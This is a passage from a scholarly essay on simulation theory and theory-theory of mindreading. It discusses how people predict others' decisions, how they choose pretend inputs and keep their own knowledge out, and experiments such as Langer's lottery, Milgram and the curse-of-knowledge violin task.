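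Both methods use facts about the situation, and a predictor can be wrong about these without being wrong about minds. But the pretender must also turn the situation into beliefs and desires. The notice on the café counter is part of Frank's situation, but Maria has to leave it out of her pretence because he hasn't seen it, and this relies on a claim about what Frank has noticed. A person who is actually in the target's place mostly avoids this step, because they will notice what the target would if their eyesight and interests are similar.

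Speech and behaviour provide inputs when the situation does not. Goldman discussed a story about a mother who was baking, told her autistic son that she had no cloves, and asked him to go out and get some. He came back from a boutique with a bag of women's clothes. Goldman thought the son understood that she wanted something but failed to imagine himself in her place, where a sudden desire for clothes would have seemed absurd. Stich and Nichols replied that nothing in the story shows that the son attributed any desire to her. He may just have done what he thought she told him to do.

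They did think that Goldman's reading suggested a further use for simulation. Practical reasoning produces new desires as well as decisions. A cook who wants to follow a recipe and discovers that it calls for cloves will normally come to want cloves. If a listener can run this process off-line, one simulation can supply an input for a later one. But the listener has to start from a desire, here the mother's goal of baking, and has to infer it from what she is doing. That inference requires general information about how behaviour reveals desire, such as that people usually ask for things because they want them, and this information can be false.

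People also rely on what they know about groups and characters. Stich and Nichols gave the example of predicting whether a devout Catholic will take a job at a hospital that performs abortions. If the predictor mistakenly believes that all devout Catholics think they will go to Hell for working there, the predictor will include a fear of Hell among the pretend inputs and predict a refusal, when the target may have no such fear. This mistake is about what members of a church believe, not about how beliefs and desires lead to decisions, so even if all our information about groups were false, Churchland's argument would gain very little.

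Traits are a harder case. Short and Riggs mention imagining how a pompous colleague with an inflated idea of his own abilities will react to a success. The predictor could treat the trait as a source of inputs and pretend to believe that the success was fully deserved. But "pompous" also describes how the colleague forms beliefs about himself, since he takes good news as proof of his talent and plays down bad news. This is information about how his mind in particular works.

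### What ignorance should not affect

Stich and Nichols's test of ignorance relies on cognitive penetrability, a term they took from Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it somewhat differently. In their sense, a capacity is cognitively penetrable if what a person knows or doesn't know about a subject affects how well the capacity works on that subject. Predictions that rest on a theory of minds should be penetrable. If people simulate instead, Stich and Nichols say that "what we don't know won't hurt us", meaning that ignorance about minds shouldn't make the predictions worse.

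The obvious place to look is behaviour that surprises people, and one of Stich and Nichols's examples was belief perseverance. Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. They told some participants that they were unusually good at this and others that they were unusually bad, then explained about an hour later that the results had been bogus. When the participants later had to say how good they would be at the task, they still believed what they had first been told. Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students who hadn't come across it and asked them what the participants would say. The students were wrong more often than not.

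Theory-theory's simple explanation is that folk psychology contains nothing about belief perseverance. Simulation theory has more difficulty, because the students would probably have shown the effect themselves if they had taken the test. Simulating the test with their own minds should therefore have given them the right answer.

Harris replied that the students had used the wrong inputs. The participants were told that they had done well and believed it for an hour before they learned that the result was false. The students heard both facts in a single story and could discount the result immediately, so they never had the naive confidence that the participants kept after the evidence was discredited.

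Stich and Nichols admired this reply for being testable. If Harris is right, predictors should do better when they get the two pieces of information an hour apart. Stich and Nichols tried this on a handful of students, and most still gave the wrong answer. They didn't claim this was a proper experiment, and they gave no figures for either of their trials.

Ross's own study provides some evidence for Harris's view. Short and Riggs note that Ross also had people watch a whole session through a one-way mirror, and that these observers kept believing in the participants' abilities after learning that the results were bogus. People who follow the events as they happen can therefore make the same error. However, the observers were judging how good the participants were, not predicting what the participants would think of themselves, so it is unclear whether they would have predicted this correctly.

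Stich and Nichols took a more striking example from Bierbrauer's work on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In Milgram's study, an experimenter told participants to give a man electric shocks of increasing strength whenever he made a mistake. The shocks weren't real, but the participants thought they were, and 26 of the 40 went on to the strongest one. Milgram had also described the experiment to fourteen Yale students and asked them how many of a hundred people would give the strongest shock, and their highest estimate was three.

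Harris's reply applies to the Yale students because they had only a description to work from, but it applies less easily to Bierbrauer's observers. In 1973 Bierbrauer had people watch a word-for-word re-enactment of a session in which one participant obeyed to the end, and then asked them to predict what others would do. They consistently and greatly underestimated how many would obey, even when they had played the participant's part themselves in a vivid re-enactment.

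Bierbrauer's study is the best evidence of the period against the wrong-inputs defence, though he hadn't designed it to test simulation theory. His observers had much richer inputs than Milgram's students and made the same kind of mistake. A false belief about people, such as that only an unusually weak or cruel person would obey such orders, would explain the mistake well. Simulation theorists can still reply that someone who plays a part presumably knows that nobody is getting shocks, and that the pressure to obey may feel quite different without the fear that someone is being hurt.

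### The lottery tickets

The two sides argued most over an experiment with lottery tickets. In 1975 Ellen Langer reported that she had organised a football pool in an insurance office and sold tickets for a dollar each. She let some people choose their ticket and gave others no choice. The day before the game, she asked how much they would want for selling it back. People who had chosen their ticket wanted more than four times as much, although every ticket was equally likely to win. Langer called this an illusion of control.

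In 1992, Stich and Nichols read a description of the study to undergraduates and asked what Langer's participants would do. The students expected no significant difference. Harris and Goldman objected that the inputs were wrong again. Each of Langer's participants had experienced only one condition, and several days passed before she offered to buy the tickets. The students heard about both conditions within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism, and in 1996, with Alan Leslie and David Klein, they reported two experiments meant to answer it.

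The first tested whether the delay mattered. Nichols and colleagues told 30 people individually that they would judge whether fifteen sentences were grammatical and be entered in a lottery for $30 as a reward. Half received a numbered ticket, and the other half picked one of three. After the participants had judged sentences for about five minutes, the experimenter said he might need some tickets back for other participants and asked them to write down a selling price. The difference appeared even without a long delay.

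For the second experiment, the researchers filmed an actor going through the same procedure. They made two tapes that differed only in the first two minutes, in which the actor either received a ticket or chose one. Each observer watched one tape and predicted the actor's judgements about the sentences and the price he would write down. Because some observers predicted absurdly high prices, the researchers also calculated the averages without any prediction above $15.

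| Average price | No choice of ticket | Choice of ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in Langer's office pool | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| Asked in the 1996 experiment (15 people in each group) | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Predicted by observers (39 and 38 people) | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Predicted by observers, leaving out prices above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the two groups of observers was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues argued that a simulation can go wrong in only two ways: the predictor's decision-making system differs from the target's, or the pretend inputs are wrong. They thought the first unlikely because the observers and the ticket-holders came from the same population. They thought the second unlikely because the observers had watched everything as it happened, and those they interviewed afterwards all remembered whether the actor had chosen his ticket. That left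 theory-theory, which holds that the observers failed because folk psychology contains no information about this effect.

The observers did much better on the sentences, predicting 84 per cent of the answers correctly. Nichols and colleagues themselves found it plausible that people predict such judgements by using their own sense of grammar. If so, the same people probably used their own minds as a model for one question on the answer sheet and, if theory-theory is right, stored information for the other, which is consistent with a hybrid account.

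The experiment gives only weak support to the argument based on it. The man on the tape was an actor, so he had no real selling price against which to check the observers' predictions. The researchers could only compare the observers' averages with the prices that 30 other people had asked. With the highest predictions excluded, the observers did expect a higher price from the man who chose, by $1.15 rather than $4.69. With fewer than 40 people in each group and such scattered answers, a non-significant result is poor evidence that observers expected no difference.

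Anton Kühberger and three colleagues raised a more basic problem in 1995, when all four of their experiments failed to replicate the findings of Langer and of Nichols and colleagues. They also could not find a published replication of Langer's lottery study, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). If there was no effect, the observers were right not to predict one. If there was an effect but it depended on an unknown combination of circumstances, nobody could be sure that the observers had taken in the ones that mattered.

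Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) answered both points in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*. They thought Kühberger's participants, who were presumably Austrian, might think about chance and responsibility differently from Americans. In any case, they argued, the effect didn't have to be easy to reproduce, because it had occurred in their own experiment and a simulator who watched the same events should have predicted it. Kühberger had suggested that the personal contact with the experimenter or the nature of the sentence task might matter, but both were on the tape. Kühberger's group also suggested that observers who saw the actor might have relied on his behaviour instead of simulating him. Nichols, Stich and Leslie replied that people can usually see the person whose behaviour they are predicting, so if seeing the person stopped them from simulating, simulation could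 explain very little of everyday mindreading.

Their first answer works only if the difference between the two groups of 15 ticket-holders was real. In groups that small, a few unusually high prices could have produced it by chance, and four failed replications make that more likely. If it was due to chance, observers could not be expected to predict it.

Later research has made the effect look even more doubtful. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*. In one, people either chose their lottery numbers or received random ones, then rated their chances of winning on a nine-point scale. The averages were 5.49 for those who chose and 5.45 for those who did not. In another, participants could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Monson, James and colleagues (2024) followed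 up the last of these experiments with 3,064 people in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*. They hid a prize in one of three boxes and told everyone that the chances were equal. About 22 per cent still gave the boxes unequal chances, whether or not they had chosen a box.

These studies show that choosing a ticket rarely makes people think it more likely to win. They don't settle whether choosing makes people ask for more money, because most of them measured beliefs and bets, not selling prices. Klusowski and colleagues mention that choosers might instead ask for more because they like the ticket they picked, or because they expect to feel worse if they sell it and it wins. If regret is the reason, theory-theory no longer has an easy explanation either, because people know about regret. The lottery experiment is therefore weak evidence for either side.

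A better case is the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for an object one owns than one would pay to get it. Loewenstein and Adler let students examine a mug with the university's logo on it, then asked about half of them to imagine owning it and say what price they would sell it for. Shortly afterwards, every student got a mug and a real chance to trade it for cash. Nichols and colleagues report that in one group, the students had predicted an average of $3.73 but then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46.

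These students were predicting their own decisions a few minutes ahead, so their decision-making systems could hardly have differed from the target's. They had already seen the mug and only had to pretend that it was theirs. Nichols and colleagues argued that if simulation fails with such an easy input, it is hard to see how people could use it successfully anywhere else. A simulation theorist can plausibly answer that owning a thing produces an attachment that imagining ownership does not. But a theorist who says this must admit that a predictor can get every fact about the situation right and still have the wrong inputs.

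### Whether "wrong inputs" can excuse any failure

Stich and Nichols had already objected to this sort of answer. A pretend belief or desire always differs from a real one in some way, so a simulation theorist can blame any failed prediction on such a difference. Unless the theorist says in advance which features of the situation the inputs must match, no experiment could count against simulation. Also, if inputs are so easy to get wrong, people should fail far more often than they do when they judge whether a driver will let them merge or whether a friend wants to end a conversation.

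The puzzle is less serious than it looks, because people have had years of practice at choosing inputs for drivers and friends, while hardly anyone has had to predict the resale price of a lottery ticket. The complaint about testing is fair, but it also applies to theory-theory, as Stich and Nichols acknowledged in 1997. Whenever people make a systematic mistake, a theory-theorist can say that folk psychology is wrong or incomplete on that point, and theory-theory doesn't predict where the gaps are.

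By then they had also given up part of their original claim, in response to Heal. She agreed that a simulator doesn't need to know any psychology, provided that the simulation is properly set up and runs smoothly. But she denied that false beliefs can't affect it, and Stich and Nichols sorted her reasons by the stage that the false belief affects. It can affect the choice of inputs, as in the example of the Catholic. It can affect the process, as when a predictor is too angry to reason as a calm target would because she wrongly thinks that someone has deliberately erased her files. Or it can affect what the predictor does with the result. For example, Maria may disregard her own simulation if she has heard that a close friend of Frank's expects him to go home.

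So evidence that false beliefs affect predictions is not, by itself, evidence against simulation. Stich and Nichols accepted this but doubted that simulation could explain the experiments, because nobody had named a belief that might have misled the observers of the lottery tape or the students with the mug. Heal agreed with them about that.

Heal's own explanation was that pretend states don't have all the effects of real ones. She suggested that an imagined belief can lead to further thoughts only by steps that are rational, or at least intelligible, so simulation will miss any decision with an irrational cause. Owning a mug doesn't make it better, so it isn't rational to want more money for it because you own it. Stich and Nichols objected that Heal had no independent standard of rationality. They cited a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which two men get stuck in the same traffic jam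 and arrive at the airport half an hour late. The first learns that his flight left on time, and the second that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the people asked, 96 per cent predicted that the second man would be more upset. Stich and Nichols thought this prediction was probably right, but it is hard to see why his reaction is more rational than the mug owner's. They suspected that Heal was counting as rational whatever people can predict correctly.

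Stich and Nichols proposed keeping Heal's idea without the appeal to rationality. On their version, some mental processes respond to pretend inputs and others don't, and only research can show which. Ordinary people's failed predictions then can't be used to decide between simulation and theory, because both can explain them. Stich and Nichols suggested studying people with impaired decision-making instead. If these people could still predict others' decisions normally, that would be evidence against simulation.

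The wrong-inputs defence can also be supported as Harris intended, by identifying the missing input and showing that people predict better when they have it. Kühberger returned to the question with a different effect, the reported tendency to prefer the rightmost of several identical things. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kühberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a series of experiments in which the preference appeared only when the objects were arranged in a particular way, and people could predict it correctly if they had adequate material to imagine it with. Few people have any opinion about the rightmost object in a row, so these correct predictions probably don't come from a stored theory.

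Short and Riggs propose more generally that simulators leave out the target's cognitive biases as inputs, usually because they don't share the target's emotions. Milgram's Yale students were calm when they made their predictions, but of the 40 participants in the experiment itself, 14 showed signs of nervous laughter and three had uncontrollable seizures. Short and Riggs argue that this stress brought out a bias towards conformity, which the students neither felt nor simulated. They explain belief perseverance in the same way. Ross's participants were wired to electrodes and had just heard something flattering or hurtful about themselves, whereas Stich and Nichols's students had only heard a story.

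This improves on the bare claim that some input was wrong, because it specifies what kind of error to expect. A predictor who leaves out a bias should predict behaviour that is more reasonable than what people do. It also implies that predictions should improve as the predictor's emotional state comes closer to the target's. Researchers could test that by measuring how much stress people feel during a re-enactment of Milgram's study before asking them how many others would obey. If the role-players who felt the most stress still expected almost everyone to refuse, that would be evidence against the proposal. Bierbrauer's results already suggest the proposal is wrong, unless his re-enactment left people fairly calm.

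The proposal is less successful at explaining a study of married couples by Kruger and Gilovich, who asked husbands and wives how responsible each was for various good and bad events in the marriage, and how they expected their partner to answer. People expected their partners to claim the credit and avoid the blame. In fact the partners tended to overstate their part in both kinds of event, probably because people remember their own actions better than someone else's. Short and Riggs say that the predictors failed to simulate this effect of memory. They add that talking about one's marriage may create the emotional difference, though they admit that the difference is harder to spot in this study.

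But leaving out the effect of memory should have led people to expect a roughly fair division of responsibility. Instead they expected a different bias, in favour of the self. Kruger and Gilovich also asked undergraduates to predict the couples' answers and explain their predictions, and 83 per cent explained at least one by saying that people are motivated to make themselves look good. A general belief about human selfishness, false in this case, accounts for both the predictions and the explanations, which is the pattern a stored theory should produce.

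Short and Riggs also allow for mismatches in reasoning. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive reasoning from slow, careful reasoning, and a predictor who thinks slowly about someone who decided quickly may get the decision wrong. This would help explain the mug case, where strong emotion is unlikely. But if a theorist can appeal to a difference in reasoning whenever there is no difference in emotion, the defence becomes nearly as flexible as before. To keep it testable, the theorist has to specify beforehand which difference applies to a given case.

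Short and Riggs think people do simulate one kind of bias, the kind they know about. Someone who knows that a colleague overrates himself can allow for it, even if they don't overrate themselves. Short and Riggs warn that this doesn't prove people use a theory, because a rule can describe a process that doesn't use the rule. The warning is reasonable when the simulator's own mind produces the bias, as it may have done for the people behind Ross's mirror. It is less convincing when the simulator doesn't share the bias. A modest person's own thinking won't produce the colleague's inflated opinion of himself, so they have to add it based on what they believe about him. That belief is a correcting theory, and it is false if the colleague boasts only because he is nervous.

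## Keeping one's own knowledge and preferences out

Maria may choose the right pretend inputs for Frank and still mispredict him. She knows that the café has no beer, and if this knowledge affects her simulation, she will underestimate how likely he is to go in. Perner and Brandl (2009), in *Simulation à la Goldman*, quote Goldman's advice that a mindreader should often "quarantine his own idiosyncratic desires and beliefs (etc.) from the simulation routine". Maria has to keep out only what is idiosyncratic, meaning what Frank doesn't share, because the simulation needs her other beliefs, such as those about doors and money.

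When quarantine fails, the prediction is biased towards what the predictor knows or wants. Psychologists call this an egocentric error. The reverse is an altercentric error, in which someone else's belief affects one's own thoughts or actions.

Simulation theorists have often cited egocentric errors in their favour, since people who use their own minds as a model risk mixing in their own states. De Vignemont and Mercier (2016), in *Under Influence*, reply that if simulation lets people mistake their own beliefs for someone else's, it should also lead them to mistake someone else's beliefs for their own. They also think such confusion could be an evolutionary disadvantage, which would make it less plausible that mindreading evolved as simulation. So it matters how common each kind of error is.

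### What predictors know

Almost all adults pass the test about Maxi's chocolate, so a study of adults needs a finer measure than right or wrong. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, asked for probabilities. In the story, Vicki puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Participants divided 100 per cent among the containers to show how likely Vicki was to look in each one first.

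Participants should expect Vicki to look in the blue container, whatever they know themselves. Birch and Bloom told one group that the violin was now in the red container, another that it was in the purple one, and a third only that Denise had moved it. People who knew it was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34 per cent on average, against 23 per cent for those who didn't know where it was. They also gave blue a lower chance, 59 per cent instead of 71. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults suffer from a "curse of knowledge", but only when they can find a reason why the other person might act in line with that knowledge. Here, Vicki might plausibly go to the red container because it is where the violin used to be.

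Each group in the original study had only about 50 people. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, wanted to use the task to measure how well individual adults read minds, and ran it seven times with 3,074 people in total. The original effect, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers), was 0.47, nearly as large as in similar tests of three- and four-year-olds. Over the seven new experiments it was 0.20. In the largest, people who knew the violin was in the red container gave red a 22 per cent chance, and those who didn't know gave it 17 per cent.

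Even this smaller effect may not be a failure of quarantine. In one experiment, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt added a group who heard that Denise had rearranged the containers but heard nothing about her touching the violin. This group had no secret knowledge to keep out, yet they gave the red container a probability of 29 per cent, compared with 22 per cent from people who knew that the violin had moved but not where. When the researchers combined all seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container didn't significantly reduce the probability that people gave to blue, the correct answer. Adults seem to be quite good at keeping a known fact out of a simple prediction, at least when the story makes it obvious that the other person doesn't know it.

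In hindsight bias, people who have learned an outcome overestimate how well they would have predicted it, and telling them to resist the bias doesn't get rid of it. This looks like the same failure to set aside one's own knowledge that causes errors about other people's false beliefs, except that the target is one's earlier self. But *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) reports that the two errors are both robust but unrelated at any age from preschool onwards. If a single ability to hold back one's knowledge explained both, people who were bad at one should tend to be bad at the other. The missing correlation is some evidence against a single ability, though measures that are unreliable for individuals, as Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt found the violin task to be, can also hide a real correlation.

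### What predictors want

Preferences can distort a prediction in the same way. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein studied this using the endowment effect. They had owners and buyers of the same object estimate each other's prices, and both groups expected the other's price to be closer to their own than it was.

The two mistakes may have different causes, even though they look symmetrical. An owner estimating what a buyer will pay has to set aside an attachment to the object that the buyer lacks, whereas a buyer estimating an owner's price has to imagine that attachment. So only the owner's mistake is plainly a failure of quarantine. The buyer's is closer to that of the students who underestimated what they would ask for a mug they didn't yet own, which a simulation theorist would blame on wrong inputs. A theory-theorist can explain both mistakes by supposing that people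 falsely believe that owning a thing doesn't affect how much one values it.

### Pretending not to know

In most of this research, people predict what someone else will think or do. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) instead had people play games as if they lacked a piece of knowledge, and compared their behaviour with how people play when they really lack it. This tests quarantine in detail, because each move shows whether the knowledge has affected it.

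In one game, Battleship, 500 people searched a 25-square grid for three hidden ships. In the other, Hangman, 501 people guessed the letters of a hidden word after learning its length and category. Everyone played five normal games and five in which they could see the solution throughout but had to play as if they couldn't. Before each pretend game of Hangman, they also had to type the word. The researchers promised a bonus to those whose pretend games resembled the games of people who didn't know the solution.

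| | Playing normally | Pretending not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of clicks in Battleship | 16.05 | 15.83 |
| Average number of wrong letters in Hangman | 1.94 | 2.80 |
| How much faster hits were than misses in Battleship | 109 ms | 293 ms |
| Spread in the number of misses in Battleship (standard deviation) | 2.60 | 1.61 |
| First guess of B or N for the fruit -A-A-A | 90% | 78% if the answer was BANANA, 29% if it was PAPAYA |

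In many ways, the pretence was very good. Pretenders needed almost as many clicks as real players to find the ships, and they made more mistakes on the words that real players found harder, with a correlation of 0.97. Their wrong guesses were sensible for someone who didn't know the answer. They also slowed down after a hit, as real players did, and took longest over decisions of moderate uncertainty, although they knew the answers. Other participants who watched replays picked out the pretenders 51 per cent of the time in both games, no better than chance.

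A simple computer classifier did better, at 72 per cent in Battleship and 60 per cent in Hangman, because pretenders differed from real players in consistent ways. In Battleship they exaggerated the difference in speed between hits and misses. Their games were too typical, with few very lucky or unlucky ones, and they repeated the same sequence of guesses across games. In Hangman they relied more on common letters, whatever the word on the screen looked like.

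Mazor and colleagues conclude that these differences arose because pretenders consulted a simplified model of how they themselves make decisions, which the researchers compare to a cartoon. If people had instead tried to suppress the solution and only partly succeeded, it should have pulled their guesses in a different direction in each game and made their games more varied, but the games were more alike. The researchers can't rule out that some people managed to ignore the solution altogether and then just played. But only 6 per cent in Battleship and 2 per cent in Hangman mentioned doing anything like that, and the main results held without them.

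The mistakes with fruit show that keeping an answer out is only part of the task. Almost everyone who really has to complete -A-A-A thinks of BANANA. Of the pretenders who knew that the word was PAPAYA, many avoided the letter P, presumably because they realised that PAPAYA is hard to guess. Yet few tried B or N, and many chose letters that are in neither word. They managed not to use the answer they knew, but knowing it seems to have stopped them from thinking of BANANA. Mazor and colleagues suggest that people can observe themselves weighing up possibilities but not coming up with them, and so can simulate only the weighing. They also allow that a word may be harder to suppress than a pattern of ships.

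Mazor and colleagues take their findings to support simulation over a "quasiscientific theory" of mental states. However, the simulation they describe runs on a model of the pretender's decision-making system, whereas Goldman's runs on the system itself. The model can be inaccurate, as it was about how much faster hits are than misses, and it is a theory in the broad sense. If people use the same model to predict others, their ignorance about minds can affect a simulation even when every input is right. The experiments don't show that people do this, since all the pretenders were simulating themselves, and with the solution on the screen, which must have made it unusually hard to ignore.

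### When someone else's belief leaks back

If Maria simulates Frank's belief that the café has beer, she temporarily has something like that belief herself, and it might affect what she does. If she only believes that Frank has this belief, her own view of the café should be unaffected. Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test simulation in *Testing "quarantined" metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*. Their title uses "quarantined" for keeping the other person's belief out of one's own, the reverse of what Goldman meant.

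In the first two experiments, two people, an agent and a searcher, watched an experimenter bury a ping-pong ball in a trough of sand 90 centimetres long. The experimenter later moved the ball 50 centimetres. On some trials the agent left the room before the move and came back with a false belief about where the ball was. The searcher, who had seen everything, then had to mark where the ball really was. If the agent's false belief had affected the searchers, their marks should have shifted towards the old location.

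The marks shifted by about a centimetre, roughly the width of a finger. In the first experiment, with 34 pairs, this happened when the searcher had just been asked the colour of the agent's glove, but not when the question was which hand it was on. The question about the hand was meant to strengthen the effect by making the searcher adopt the agent's point of view. Over both questions together, there was no significant shift. In the second experiment, with 34 new pairs and no questions, the marks shifted by a similar amount.

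Samuel and colleagues suspected that people's knowledge of the ball's real position might be hiding a larger effect. So in a third experiment, with 64 pairs, they drew a curtain and told the searchers only that the ball had moved. The searchers had to guess where it was, so knowledge of its new position couldn't interfere with any effect of the agent's belief. They guessed an average of 31.4 centimetres from the old location when the agent thought the ball was still there, and 28.3 centimetres when the agent also knew that it had moved. The difference was in the opposite direction to what simulation predicts and wasn't significant. The data were about three and a half times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, though the researchers had planned to require a ratio of six.

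They conclude that the first two results were probably flukes and that the evidence favours theory-theory's picture, in which people represent another's belief without adopting it. The third experiment is the strongest, but its searchers had less reason to think about the agent because nobody asked them to predict what the agent would do. Goldman's high-level simulation is partly voluntary, so he need not expect people to simulate a bystander's belief while looking for a ball. The results count against automatic simulation of beliefs, but much less against simulation by someone trying to make a prediction.

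A study by Speiger and colleagues, which Samuel and colleagues describe, is more relevant to deliberate simulation. People who did an online version of the task showed no altercentric error when they searched only for themselves. But those who had first spent a block of trials working out where the other person would look shifted towards that person's false belief in the next block. One would expect this if they had simulated the belief and not entirely got rid of it. Samuel and colleagues prefer a more mundane explanation, that the practice made the first location more noticeable or got people used to setting their own view aside.

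People also seem to quarantine well in the usual direction, keeping their own knowledge out of their judgments about what others think. In a further experiment with the same trough, Samuel and colleagues asked people where the agent thought the ball was. The answers were very accurate, with no significant shift towards where participants knew the ball to be. So in this task, at least, neither kind of error is large enough to show that people rely on simulation.

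### Whether pretend states bring a theory with them

Quarantine might need a theory even when it works perfectly. Perner and Brandl argue that Goldman's way of separating pretence from belief threatens the distinction between simulation and theory. Davies raised this threat, known as collapse, in 1994. On one view, people know a theory tacitly if the causal steps in their thinking match the logical steps in the theory. Maria's decision-making system leads from a desire and a belief to a decision, as the law of the practical syllogism does. By that standard, Maria tacitly knows the law, and she applies a theory to Frank when she uses the system to simulate him.

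To resist collapse, simulation theorists need some difference between going through a series of mental states and representing that series. Perner and Brandl use the example of a psychopath knocking at the door. If Maria heard him at her own door, she would believe that he was knocking and then that he was about to come in. If she theorises about another woman in that position, she believes that the woman believes he is knocking, and then that the woman believes he is about to come in. Maria wouldn't have these beliefs about beliefs at her own door, so her theorising doesn't reproduce what the woman goes through. A simulation is supposed to reproduce it, starting from an imagined knock instead of a real one.

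But Maria must not end up really believing that a psychopath is outside, or she will lock the door. Goldman avoids this by having her go through pretend beliefs, which differ in kind from real ones. The objection is that she then goes through a series of states that correspond to the woman's beliefs instead of reproducing them. Perner and Brandl hold that a process that shares its target's structure only to represent the target is still a way of representing it. If so, a series of pretend beliefs is hard to distinguish from a tacit theory of how beliefs follow from one another.

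They also consider letting the simulator have real beliefs that operate in a special pretend mode, but reject this as factually untenable. They briefly propose instead that the simulator has ordinary beliefs and desires with altered contents. Presumably Maria would believe something about an imagined situation, and the content of this belief would keep her from locking the door. They don't deny that people can be in pretend states, only that those states have the function Goldman gives them. Tooming doubts that pretend desires are a different kind of state from real ones. If they aren't, Goldman can't explain how people quarantine their preferences by saying that the simulation uses a different kind of state.

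Goldman replied to Perner and Brandl in the same symposium. His definition of simulation provides a good defence, because it requires a pretend belief to resemble a real one, which it can do without being one. The further requirement of reuse makes the defence stronger. Maria's decision-making system is structured as it is because she needs it to make her own decisions, and she would have it even if she had never thought about anyone else. So its structure does not exist only to represent other people, even if her pretend beliefs do.

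This defence doesn't resolve Davies's original worry, because someone with a generous enough view of tacit knowledge will still say that Maria's system contains a theory. But that theory would be about how beliefs and desires lead to decisions. It wouldn't include what Frank has seen or what he likes, so it couldn't help her decide what to quarantine.

### Knowing what to leave out

Quarantine involves two tasks that are easy to confuse: stopping a belief or desire from affecting the simulation, and knowing which beliefs and desires to stop. The first is an ability, like holding one's breath. A person may be good or bad at it, but it involves no claim about anyone that could be false. The second requires Maria to believe something about Frank, for example that he hasn't seen the notice.

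The experiments mostly test the first task, because the researchers have already done the second for the participants. Participants learn from the story that Vicki was out of the room, and from the Battleship instructions exactly what to ignore. In ordinary life nobody supplies this information. Suppose the café also announced the shortage online and Frank read about it on the bus. Maria may keep the notice out of her simulation perfectly and confidently predict that he will go in for a beer. She has then made the opposite of an egocentric error by leaving out something he does know, and better self-control wouldn't have prevented it.

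On the Nichols and Stich model, the updating mechanism does some of this selection. Maria needs information about Frank to choose the supposition that the café has beer, but she needs no more to exclude her conflicting belief that the barrels are empty. She may also have noticed several customers leaving with sour faces. The mechanism wouldn't remove this observation, because it doesn't contradict the supposition that there is beer, and it could still make her expect Frank to hesitate. To leave it out, she has to realise that Frank wasn't there to see the customers.

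A mindreader needs more information about the other person to keep out her own preferences than to keep out her own knowledge, because preferences rarely contradict one another. If Maria hates crowded rooms and the café is full, her dislike can remain in the simulation alongside Frank's desire for a beer and produce a decision to go home. Whether it belongs there depends on how Frank feels about crowds. She may be able to tell what he can see from where he is standing, but not how he feels about crowds. For that, she has to remember what he is like or guess from what most people are like.

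If Maria is wrong about Frank and crowds, she has learned something about Frank. A mistake in a general rule would affect more of her predictions. She might assume that people know only what they have seen or been told. She would then expect Frank to walk in past a row of empty barrels by the door, even though he could work out from them that the beer had gone.

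## Correcting for a mind that works differently

Suppose the café has beer again, and a bar round the corner sells the same beer at half the price. Frank knows both prices and would rather save money. Maria knows this, so to predict what he'll do, she pretends to have his beliefs and desires, and decides on the bar. But Frank goes into the café, because he rarely compares options and usually takes the first one that will do. Maria got his beliefs and desires right and kept her own out, but her decision-making system compares prices and his usually doesn't.

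She could add another input to the simulation, such as a dislike of walking, so that her system chooses the café, as he did. But the next time Frank wants a beer with no café in sight, she will expect him to go home, when he will actually walk until he finds one. Adding a desire can make a simulation match one decision by someone who decides differently, but the simulation is likely to get other decisions wrong.

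### When similarity is enough

Dennett's suspension bridge is the extreme case of a target that works differently. Heal and Goldman granted that simulating a bridge takes a theory, but denied that simulating something relevantly similar to oneself does. In 1989 Goldman set two conditions for this similarity, which Davies (1994) quotes in *The Mental Simulation Debate*. The simulator and the target must start in the same or corresponding mental states, and the same cognitive process must drive what follows in both. If both conditions hold, the two end up in matching states, and the simulator needs no theory of what the process is or how it works. Maria's prediction about the cheaper bar met the first condition but not the second.

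Jackson replied in *All that can be at issue in the theory-theory/simulation debate* (1999) that simulators have to assume that the other person's mind is similar to their own. One answer is that salt dissolves without knowing any chemistry. This is a good answer as far as it goes, since Goldman's conditions have to be true but nobody has to believe them.

However, salt doesn't dissolve in cooking oil, and nothing in the salt indicates that the liquid is different. Similarly, Maria's decision-making system will produce a decision for anyone whose beliefs and desires she feeds into it, whether or not they decide as she does, so she can't learn from the simulation whether the target met the second condition. Jackson's objection is therefore weak against someone who simulates everybody in the same way, but much stronger against someone who makes exceptions, because she needs some indication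 that a particular target is different.

Gordon's answer to the question of what to simulate in the first place is that treating something as having a mind means treating it as another "I", whose place one could take in imagination. People can imagine themselves in a bridge's place, but then they are also fancifully giving the bridge a mind. This would explain why Maria simulates Frank and not the café's awning, without attributing to her any assumption about similarity. But Frank and a friend who compares every price are equally good candidates for another "I", so Gordon's answer doesn't help her treat the two differently.

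### Gordon's corrected projections

Gordon thinks that Maria can imagine being Frank, and not just being in Frank's place. In his own example, the simulator imagines being a Mr Tees. They shift the centre of their mental map to him, so that "I" refers to him within the imagining, and become him much as an actor becomes a character. Once in character, they already represent his state of mind without needing to make a judgement about it. If Maria imagined being Frank, she would stop comparing prices and settle for the first place that will do. She wouldn't have to think that this is how Frank decides, and she might not be able to put it into words.

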